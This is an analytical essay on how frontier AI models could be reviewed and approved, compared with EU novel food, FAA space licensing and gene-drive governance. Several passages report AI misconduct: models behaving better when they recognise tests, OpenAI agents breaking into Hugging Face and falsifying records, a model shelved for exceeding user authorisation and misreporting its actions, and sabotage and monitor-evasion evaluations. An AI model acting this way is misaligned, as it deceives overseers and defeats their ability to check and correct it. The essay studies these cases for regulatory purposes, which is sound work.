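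The framework under the June executive order is no easier to examine. After a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project but then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it has more money and publishes some of its methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. Another laboratory can read how they built the simulation and argue that it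 was unrealistic, a kind of criticism CAISI no longer receives.

Some of the strongest reviewers are now outside government. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. But an organisation that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

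### What tests before release can miss

Even a well-funded reviewer finds only what the tests reveal. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) retells an example from the history of US drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. The product passed its laboratory's checks for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

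AI testers know to look for dangerous abilities, but their results depend on how hard they try. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server on 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. An attacker who lets it try 50 times, and can see when an attempt has worked, succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Better tools, more computing time or a little extra training can raise the figure further. A test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, and a reviewer would need an upper limit to approve it. Testers also have nothing like the margin of 200 in food safety, because nobody has found a natural equivalent of dose to measure.

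Testers' choices also affect a model's score. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks with good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited written reasoning. The measurement still depended heavily on how METR handled what it detected in the runs, so two competent teams could give the same model quite different scores.

An AI model, unlike a novel food such as an algal oil, may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's published description of that model, which considers this possibility. Anthropic thought the model might assist with misuse more often in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises bad requests, in which case it would be just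 as careful with real users. When the researchers altered the model's internal processing to suppress such thoughts, it mentioned tests less often, but the change had much less effect on awareness that it did not put into words.

Running more tests doesn't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1 percent of runs. Ten times as many runs will give a more precise estimate of that 0.1 percent, but the rate for customers will still be 1 percent. The testers need to make tests harder to recognise, or compare the results with records of ordinary use, which only the developer has.

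The developer knows much more than those records show. It has seen the training data, earlier versions of the model and the experiments that failed, and it knows which results surprised its staff. An outside tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks may not know what to ask.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

The most ambitious attempt so far to close this gap took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. Anthropic supplied training measurements, interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models, so METR could include those models in its study. This mattered because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from a single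 jump.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 in METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, but that other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) went beyond the finding about well-specified tasks by describing Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

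Readers have to take much of the finding on trust, because no other group can repeat the analysis from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. It had less freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post.

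The access uncovered a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that no outside test of a model would have revealed. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Neither version was false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A reviewer who had read only the public report could easily have missed that possibility.

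In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in the company's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should own no shares in the company they evaluate. However, the access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. EFSA can refuse to continue assessing a dossier until it receives the data, but if Anthropic had refused a request, METR could only have reported the refusal.

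### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes act against their commercial interests because of a test. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT the following month. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

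These questions were well chosen, given that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and falsified some of their records that summer. The hacking benchmark in the June executive order does not address these questions, so in this instance the developer's own tests covered more than the government's trigger.

But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them, set the passing standard and decided that the model had failed. Outsiders do not know the scores or how close the model came to passing. If the company had quietly lowered the standard and launched the model, outsiders would have seen only another release. The decision is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but it does not show how often models that should be stopped are released anyway.

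A rule like EFSA's on notifying studies would help here. Before running the tests that will decide a release, a developer could register them and their pass marks. It could then file all the results, including those for models it abandons. Registering every test would be impractical because developers test a model constantly during training, but the final tests before a release are few enough to register. A regulator would learn about the near misses as well as the models that companies chose to launch.

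### What approval regulation needs

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether the drug model could work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The experiments give officials evidence to judge, and companies have a reason to do them well because officials can refuse the licence. No licence depends on CAISI's tests. If the Commerce Department had a veto but no agreed experiments, it would decide largely on impressions.

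Carpenter and Ezell thought that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, for four reasons. The product is hard to define, for the same reasons that it is hard to say when an updated model needs a new approval. Officials do not know everything that could go wrong, let alone how likely each harm is. An AI model can harm people who never used it, whereas a drug mainly harms the person who takes it. And several companies may train, adapt and sell a model, while a drug usually has one sponsor who answers for it. They did not rule out approval in the future, but suggested that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve their tests.

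Salvador proposed a detailed scheme the same year, modeled more on the FAA's certification of new aircraft types than on drug approval.

1. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its protection against theft.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile the two sides write a certification basis, a list of requirements for that particular model, and the developer proposes an experiment for each.
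3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

One requirement might be that the model cannot guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The experiment could compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only a search engine, and the two sides would agree in advance how large a difference was acceptable. EFSA also sets out the evidence it needs beforehand, but it can use much the same guidance for every food, while Salvador's regulator would have to rewrite part of the test each time.

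The scheme deals well with two of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. The regulator is involved from before training, so it learns about the model along with the developer and can check security before there is a model to steal. The deployment card also specifies more clearly what the regulator has approved. The scheme is weaker on uncertainty about harms. Salvador counts the need for a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments among the main obstacles, and urges governments to work on both early. Neither Salvador nor Carpenter and Ezell considered the tests of 2024 good enough, so their positions are closer than they first appear, but Salvador thought it worth designing the procedure while the tests improved.

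Aviation is an encouraging model, but less so than Salvador suggests. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not fully explained how a piece of flight-control software worked. The FAA missed something Boeing knew, even though it had decades of experience, legal power and a mature science of testing.

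Since 2024, outside testers have gained access to more, including models without safeguards and, at Anthropic, internal training data. Regulators have also begun to replace guesses about harm with actual cases, at least for hacking, because investigators could study the break-in at Hugging Face from the agents' own records. Both changes strengthen Salvador's position.

Other changes make approval harder. As models get better at recognising tests, a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Developers now use unreleased models to build the next ones, so internal use, which Salvador treated as a way of evading approval, has become a main concern in itself. For this reason, METR had argued as early as January 2025 that testing before public release was an inadequate framework. Salvador's authorization before training would cover the period of internal use, but CAISI in its present state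 could hardly monitor every large training run.

### Whether reviewing cases builds expertise

Supporters of approval can reply that waiting for expertise is backwards, because regulators become expert by reviewing cases. They have a point. EFSA revised its novel food guidance in 2024 after years of applications had shown where dossiers fell short. METR's work on Anthropic also improved with practice. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. By the autumn, the evaluators were working with training measurements and could check a specific figure. But some of that improvement came from better access, which practice alone would not have secured.

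A reviewing body learns much less from its cases if the lessons are lost when people leave. Much of what CAISI's staff learned from 40 assessments is useful only while they or their notes remain, and several of the staff have left. EFSA's panel members also move on, but they have published hundreds of opinions in which they explain what did and did not convince them.

Reviewers also need to find out later whether their decisions were right, but rare disasters provide little feedback. Suppose developers submit 30 major models a year and one in 50 has a serious flaw that ordinary tests miss. The chance that none of a year's models has such a flaw is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. After several years without a disaster, the staff would run their tests quickly and confidently but still have little idea whether the tests catch serious flaws. If they refuse a model, they may never learn whether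 it was dangerous.

Reviewing cases thus teaches a regulator how to run an assessment, but it is a slow way to learn to predict rare failures. A regulator can get some of that experience by having developers train models with a hidden flaw and mix them in with real submissions, then measuring how often its reviewers notice. METR has tested systems that monitor AI agents in a similar way. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Such exercises don't require a licensing law, so CAISI could start them before Congress decides whether to give anyone a veto.

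## The decision rule: when to say yes

Even good tests often leave a reviewer unsure whether a product is dangerous. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when neither has enough evidence. American space officials, European food regulators and governments considering a gene drive would each treat the same limited evidence differently.

### Who has to prove what

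Under the proposed US space certificate, the government would have to justify a refusal. The Office of Space Commerce would work under a presumption of approval, so the Commerce Secretary would have to certify a mission unless one of four grounds for refusal applied.

1. The company cannot keep the commitments in the certificate, or probably won't.
2. The mission is likely to harm national security.
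3. It is likely to make the United States break an international obligation, or to damage its foreign relations.
4. It is likely to create unacceptable danger for the public or for other activities in space.

On the last three grounds, the Secretary may refuse only if no condition on the certificate would solve the problem.

An agency that objects must do so in writing and meet a four-part test. Suppose the Defense Department worries that the refuelling craft will pass too close to a military satellite. It would have to show that the danger is specific and compelling, and that its proposed remedy, such as a minimum distance of 50 kilometres, would be effective. It would also have to explain why the government cannot already deal with the danger another way, perhaps by moving the satellite, and why nothing less restrictive would do. The last requirement would probably rule out a refusal here,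 because a minimum distance would protect the satellite and still let the company fly.

General worries do not count, and neither do requests for information that go beyond the mission. If the Secretary refuses, the company must receive reasons and suggested fixes. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to "keep regulations out of the way and make it easy and fast", SpacePolicyOnline reported.

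This presumption suits missions that the agencies understand. But nobody has mined the Moon, so an agency might suspect a hazard there without being able to describe it specifically, and the presumption would still favor the company.

EU food law puts the burden of proof on the company. The European Commission may approve a novel food only if, on the available scientific evidence, it poses no safety risk to human health. The food must also not mislead consumers, and if it replaces another food, it must not be nutritionally worse. In practice, the safety standard is not absolute, because EFSA's scientists work with safety margins, such as the factor of 200 for rat studies. A company that cannot fill a gap in its data does not get approval, which is why the cannabidiol applications stalled. The Commission can also consider other legitimate factors, so a favourable opinion from EFSA does not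 guarantee approval.

Under both standards, the size of the benefits hardly matters. A cricket powder that would cut farm emissions has to be as safe as a new sweetener, and American officials could not refuse a space mission because it served no useful purpose.

For gene drives, the closest thing to a world standard is a November 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. The treaty's members agreed that gene drives might have harmful effects and that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers a release. They added that specific guidance might help with case-by-case risk assessment, according to the text quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018). They also called for precaution, which in environmental law usually means that a government can act against a serious threat without waiting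 for scientific certainty. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reports that governments should also seek the consent of indigenous and local peoples.

The decision allows a government to consider a gene drive release once it has a sound risk assessment, so it is weaker than the moratorium some negotiators described. The burden of proof is on whoever wants the release, but the decision sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. It also does not bind governments the way EU food law binds companies.

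In 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, who include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology at their congress. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that observers took the votes as support for case-by-case decisions. A coalition that favours gene-drive research welcomed the votes. They have no legal force, but they show that a complete ban could not win even among conservationists.

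The Convention's members took up the subject again in 2026. In August their scientific advisers sent them a draft decision with many passages in square brackets, marking disputed wording. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) shows that the advisers had not settled whether to adopt an action plan or only take note of it. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, an account for the campaign group Third World Network, wrote that the talks had "inched forward". The conference ended in Yerevan on 31 October with decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The announcement doesn't describe these decisions, but a worldwide ban would probably have been widely reported, so the 2018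 approach most likely still stands.

| Activity | Who must show what | If the evidence is missing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel space mission | An objecting agency must show a specific danger that conditions would not control | Approval | Proposed, voluntary |
| Novel food | The company must show that the food is safe | No approval | Binding EU law |
| Gene-drive release | Whoever wants the release must have a sound risk assessment | No release | Non-binding call to governments |
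| Frontier AI model | The June 2026 order has no test for approval | Unclear | Voluntary |

The choice of burden of proof could decide many AI cases. Suppose testers spend three weeks trying to get a model to break into a power company's network. It fails every time, but the testers suspect it recognised that it was being tested. Under the space standard, the regulator would approve the model because the suspicion is not specific enough to block it. Under the food standard, the regulator would wait for better evidence, which nobody may know how to produce.

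### The arithmetic of approval

A short calculation helps to show which burden suits which activity. Suppose a product has a probability p of being harmful, in which case it does net harm H, and that otherwise it brings a benefit B. Both amounts include the effects on everyone, not just on the company. On average, approving the product yields (1 − p)B − pH, and refusing it yields nothing. Approval is therefore better when (1 − p)B > pH, which rearranges to

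p < B/(B + H).

If officials cannot learn anything more about a product, they should approve it without review when its probability of harm is below a threshold and refuse it when the probability is above that threshold. The threshold is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. For a hypothetical benefit of 10 and harm of 190, it is 10/200, or 5 percent.

Suppose the officials now have a test that catches 80 percent of harmful products and wrongly fails 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 applications with p at 8 percent, 80 products are harmful and 920 are harmless. The test stops 64 of the harmful products and 92 of the harmless ones, so 16 harmful and 828 harmless products reach the market. Together they are worth 828 × 10 − 16 × 190 = 5,240, or about 5.2 per application. Approving everything would yield −6.0 per application, and refusing everything would yield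 0. If the review takes so long that society loses a tenth of the benefits, testing yields 4.4 per application, which is still much better than either alternative.

In this example, more than half of the products that fail are harmless. Critics of an approval system can therefore nearly always find good products that it stopped, but such cases do not show that the system does more harm than good.

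If only 1 percent of products are harmful, approving everything yields 8.0. Review yields 8.5 without the delay but only 7.6 with it, so a review that was very valuable for the riskier products is slightly worse than approving everything for the safer ones.

With the delay included, the value of review is 8.1(1 − p) − 38p. Review is better than approving everything if p is above about 1.2 percent, and better than refusing everything if p is below about 17.6 percent. Above about 17.6 percent, even a product that has passed the test is too likely to be harmful to approve. This is the strongest arithmetical argument for a moratorium, but a supporter has to believe that p is very high or that H is far larger than in this example.

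These limits affect what a review law should cover. Suppose nine applications in ten come from the 1 percent class and one from the 8 percent class. With the delay, reviewing them all yields an average of 7.3, compared with 6.6 for approving them all. Reviewing only the riskier class yields 7.6 and takes a tenth of the work. A catch-all law that covered ordinary chatbots as well as hacking agents would waste effort in the same way, unless a public screen that took little work could separate out most of the harmless cases first.

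Officials can also use the threshold to decide who should bear the burden of proof. When they know little about an applicant, their best guess of its risk is the average for its class. If that average is far below the threshold, a presumption of approval will lead to few serious mistakes. If it is near or above the threshold, the applicant should have to produce evidence.

### When the authority can change its mind

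These figures apply when approval is final. If the authority can instead withdraw a harmful product early enough to avert three quarters of the harm, H falls from 190 to 47.5, and the threshold rises from 5 percent to 17.4 percent.

| Average value per application | p = 1%, no withdrawal | p = 8%, no withdrawal | p = 8%, with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 8.0 | −6.0 | 5.4 |
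| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review, no delay | 8.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Review, with delay | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

When p is 8 percent, approving everything and withdrawing the failures yields 5.4, slightly more than review without the possibility of withdrawal. Using both review and withdrawal is better still. But the possibility of withdrawal raises the value of p above which review is worth the delay from 1.2 percent to about 4.8 percent. An authority that can act quickly after release can therefore exempt many more products from review before release.

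H stays at 190 for a gene drive or published model weights, because nobody can recall them. A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw, but somebody has to notice the harm first. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had run their code on Hugging Face servers, so expecting withdrawal to avert three quarters of the harm may be optimistic.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analysed approval, withdrawal and liability together. In their model, an activity is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Evidence arrives gradually, first from tests that the company pays for and then, after launch, from ordinary use. Everyone sees the same evidence and uses it to update q, the probability that the activity is good.

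An ideal planner would set three cutoffs for q. The lowest is for abandoning a project during testing, the middle one is for withdrawing it after launch, and the highest is for launching it. With invented values, the planner might abandon a project if q fell to 70 percent during testing, launch it if q reached 97 percent, and withdraw it if q later fell to 80 percent. The planner can launch before being certain because it can still correct a mistake by withdrawing the project.

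The company in the model earns as much from a bad product as from a good one. Without regulation, it would launch immediately and never withdraw. Liability changes this by making the company pay for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Alternatively, a regulator can order withdrawals, or control both launch and withdrawal, but the company always decides how long to keep testing.

The best combination of cutoffs and liability depends on how much of a good product's value goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, it tests weak projects for too long, because it would get all the reward from success but bear none of the harm from failure. The regulator should then keep the planner's cutoffs for launch and withdrawal, and add liability to discourage weak projects. If most of the value goes to others, as with a vaccine that slows an epidemic, the company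 gives up too early. The regulator should then drop liability and make both cutoffs more lenient, so the company is more likely to recover the cost of its tests.

Henry and colleagues find the same pattern in practice. Liability plays an important part in aircraft safety but rarely does for drugs, which have larger benefits for outsiders. They conclude that whenever governments use approval, it should be lenient relative to the planner's cutoffs. If a bad product would be a catastrophe, the planner might demand 99.9 percent confidence and the lenient regulator might still demand 99.8 percent.

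The model makes several assumptions that fit frontier AI poorly. It assumes that harm builds up while the product is on the market and stops when it is withdrawn, which does not describe a single sudden disaster well. It assumes that the regulator sees everything the company sees, but Anthropic's private risk report went further than its public one. It also assumes that the company can pay whatever liability the regulator sets. Finally, the company has no competitors, so the model leaves out the pressure to cut testing short in order to launch first.

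Other economists put more weight on measures that apply after harm occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) modelled two competing lines of research and found that liability and similar tools often work better than restrictions in advance. The best approach depends heavily on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. But Shavell has shown that liability does little to restrain a company that could pay for only a small part of the damage.

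If officials can reopen an approval, companies and their customers will also invest less in the product, because it might be withdrawn. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should promise not to review an approval again. They study activities, such as mergers, whose effects become clearer only after they begin but which are expensive to undo. Such a promise would be risky for AI agents, since customers keep connecting them to new tools, but a hospital that relies on a model might reasonably want some notice before officials withdraw it.

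### The case for adopting slowly

An authority could also approve a technology for a few uses and add more as experience accumulates. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. They found that adoption should usually be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up.

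In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves faster than the old one. If it is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety. Suppose people begin with a 20 percent belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster about once every four years. After four quiet years the belief should fall to 8.4 percent, and after eight to 3.3 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a damage threshold that changes over time, and an industry should adopt the technology when its potential damage is below that threshold. Publishers might therefore adopt it years before power companies.

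They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A permanent yearly loss that starts at D and grows at a rate g has a present value of D/(r − g), where r is society's discount rate. If r is 5 percent, the present value is 25D when the loss grows at 1 percent a year and 50D when it grows at 3 percent. Adopting the technology a year earlier adds only one year of benefits in either case, so society has more reason to wait until it knows more about the risk when the technology grows faster. If the damage stayed fixed while the benefits grew, faster growth could instead be a reason to adopt sooner.

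In this economic model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but generally does not fully correct this. The result supports approvals that specify who may use an AI model and for what. It gives weaker support to a veto over each new AI model, because the analysis concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, not the release of one version.

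The result also depends on how people learn. As *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) points out, Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis concerns learning by waiting, where evidence arrives as time passes. People also learn by doing, when they use a technology more widely and see what goes wrong. Wider use brings the benefits sooner, but it may spread a dangerous technology too far to withdraw. If most of the evidence comes from use, society learns little from a very slow start. For frontier AI, a year without serious problems is also weaker evidence than their economic model implies, because the record comes partly from AI models that developers have already replaced.

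### Disputed numbers, shared flaws and rivals

To apply the formula to an AI model, officials would have to choose values for p and H, and experts disagree about both. A test can help them estimate p but is much less help with H. Suppose three officials agree that a model has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, but the first puts the harm at 190, the second at 1,900 and the third at 10,000. With a benefit of 10, their thresholds are 5 percent, 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent. If the model passes the test in the earlier example, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.2 percent. The first official would have approved it without the test, the second now approves it, and the third still refuses. No result from this test could persuade all three to approve the release.

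A legislature could settle H for legal purposes, as state bills do when they define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage. The disagreement would then move to the drafting of the law, which the public could at least follow.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) addresses disputes about the risk itself. In its model, the usual economic remedy of taxing each release according to the harm it might do to others does not produce the best outcome, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their products are and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. The paper instead proposes that the regulator first decide whether an AI model may go straight to the public or must begin in a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model.

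This approach is close to the staged release of GPT-5.6, except that officials published no rule for ending that trial. Its success depends on the trial being both informative and contained. A few dozen companies using a model for a month would probably reveal common faults but could easily miss a rare one.

The formula also treats each release as independent of the others. Frontier models share many design features and much of their training data, and thousands of products run on a few of them, so a single flaw can appear in many models and products. Suppose ten models have the same dangerous flaw and the reviewers' test misses it 20 percent of the time. The chance of missing it in all ten would be about one in ten million if the test's mistakes were independent, but one in five if they all came from the same blind spot.

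On average, two of the ten dangerous models would get through in both cases. But simultaneous failures could do far more harm than the same number spread over several years, because a hospital that loses its computers can normally borrow help from its neighbours, unless theirs have failed too. An authority should therefore consider all the similar models already in use when it chooses H, which a company-by-company review could easily miss. It would also gain more from a second test that works differently than from repeating the first. One advantage of shared flaws is that an incident with one model is a warning about the others.

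In the formula, refusing a model leaves the world as it was, but a rival beyond the authority's reach may soon release something similar. In the 8 percent example without delay or withdrawal, approving everything yields −6.0 and review yields 5.2, a gain of 11.2. If a foreign developer releases a close copy, with the same benefits or dangers, of three in every four models the authority stops, approving everything still yields −6.0, but review yields −3.2, and the gain falls to 2.8. The harm from delay and the spending on reviewers' salaries stay the same.

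The threshold does not change, because a copy brings back the lost benefits and the averted harm in the same proportion. Refusing a dangerous model is still the right decision, but it achieves less. Kimi K3 was released in July, not long after the American models it nearly matched, which suggests that close copies are a realistic worry. Refusal also does not undo the underlying research. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical study of how to regulate companies when the regulator doesn't know how they learn about their technology, treats research as irreversible, since "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to."

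Still, the argument from rivals has limits. Other American developers would face the same review, so the argument applies only to developers outside its reach. Some harms, like the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test, come from a particular company's own operations, and a foreign copy would not necessarily reproduce them. For hacking tools, even a two-month delay before the copy appears gives defenders time to repair software. Governments might also all rely on this argument and approve a model that none would have allowed if they had decided together.

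The burden of proof for frontier AI should therefore depend mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. A presumption of approval is defensible for a hosted model with a limited set of tools, provided that being unable to test properly for a dangerous ability counts as a specific objection. For open weights, the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough even after someone has removed its safeguards. A company that already hosts a model would then need stronger evidence to publish the weights than it needed to host it.

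## How long review takes and what delay costs

A review that reaches the right decision can still do harm if the decision comes too late. The delay is hard to measure because authorities and applicants count different days. The law sets a deadline for the authority, but the authority can usually stop the clock while it waits for missing data. The applicant's wait includes those stoppages and any checks before the clock starts. An authority can therefore meet most of its deadlines while applicants wait three times as long as the deadlines allow.

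### Novel foods

EFSA has nine months to assess a novel food once it has a valid application. *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) covers 292 applications submitted between January 2018 and October 2024. On average, EFSA published its opinion 937 days after submission, or about two years and seven months. Yet it exceeded its nine months in only 26 percent of completed cases.

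| Stage | Time limit | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the assessment starts | About a month | 299 days |
| Assessment, clock running | 9 months | About 276 days |
| Assessment, clock stopped | Not counted | 353 days |
| European Commission's draft authorisation | 7 months | Not measured |

EFSA's assessments took an average of 629 days, or 276 days excluding the time companies spent answering questions. EFSA asked for more data an average of 2.7 times per application, and companies took about 130 days to answer each request.

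These averages probably understate the wait because they leave out the 107 applications EFSA was still assessing. Le Bloch and colleagues also excluded two insect applications as outliers, one of which spent 2,296 days in the initial checks alone.

Yue, Verhoeckx and colleagues (2025) measured the time to final approval in *Analysis of trends and allergenicity risk assessments in novel food approvals*. The 61 novel foods approved between 2018 and 2023 took 35.7 months on average, although the legal time limits add up to only 17 months if the clock never stops. The median stoppage was 215 days. EFSA stopped the clock three times for the partially defatted cricket powder, for a total of 413 days.

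Without case-by-case review, a company could have started selling at once, so in one sense review caused the whole delay. But a careful company would have needed some of the missing data anyway, and could have saved months by collecting it before applying. EFSA's own scientific work took less than a third of the wait. The initial checks took about as long, and they look like the easiest part to shorten. Le Bloch and colleagues, who work for the consultancy FoodChain ID, attribute the slow checks to inefficient procedures and applications of uneven quality. They suggest that the Commission stop asking EFSA to review minor changes to foods it has already assessed.

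The EU's 2018 reform of its novel food rules was meant to speed up approval. *The effect of the EU's novel food regulations on firm investment decisions* (Varacca, Soregaroli and colleagues, 2024) compared 326 applications under the old and new rules and concluded that the reform had not done so. The share of applications decided within a year fell after the reform.

### A capsule stuck in orbit

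The Californian company Varda Space Industries makes drugs in orbit. Its first capsule launched on 12 June 2023 to grow crystals of the antiviral drug ritonavir. Varda hoped to land the capsule at a military range in Utah in mid-July, but the company did not yet have a re-entry licence. An FAA official told SpaceNews (2024) that the agency had let Varda launch "at risk" because the company's schedule was tight.

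On 6 September the FAA refused the licence because Varda had not shown that it met the rules, according to an agency statement quoted by Boing Boing (2023). Payload's *USAF and FAA Deny Varda Reentry and Recovery Permission* reports that the Air Force, which runs the range, had also turned down the landing in a separate process. The FAA issued the licence on 14 February 2024. The capsule landed a week later, about seven months behind schedule, after 254 days in orbit.

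The law requires the FAA to decide within 180 days of accepting an application. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the agency can pause this period when information is missing, and that the required talks before an application do not count toward it.

Varda was the first company to seek a re-entry licence under new regulations meant to simplify licensing. Its co-founder Delian Asparouhov told SpaceNews that the delay was "a coordination problem amongst three different groups" that had never handled such a landing. The FAA blamed the application. Both accounts could be true, but either way the delay came mostly from things a general rule would not have removed. Varda would still have needed the Air Force's permission to use its range, and somebody would still have had to check where the capsule might fall, though doing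 this before the launch would have been much cheaper.

Leaving the capsule in orbit was also unsafe. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* predicted that the spacecraft would fall back uncontrolled within 11.9 years if the agency refused the licence. Most satellites largely burn up, but a re-entry capsule is built to survive and will almost certainly hit the ground. The FAA's *Launch of a Reentry Vehicle as a Payload* (2024) therefore announced that the agency would generally no longer let operators launch such a capsule until they had permission to bring it back.

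Varda's wait was also long partly because it went first. Its original licence covered one re-entry, but in June 2025, after three successful landings, the FAA allowed Varda to return capsules as often as it wants, according to AIAA's *FAA Approves Varda Space for Unlimited Reentries* (2025).

### A mosquito that changed agencies

The British company Oxitec breeds male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring. The gene is not a gene drive, because it dies out unless the company keeps releasing males. Authorities in Florida considered using the mosquitoes after an outbreak of dengue in Key West in 2009 and 2010 (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015, *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes*). Oxitec released its first mosquitoes in Florida in 2021.

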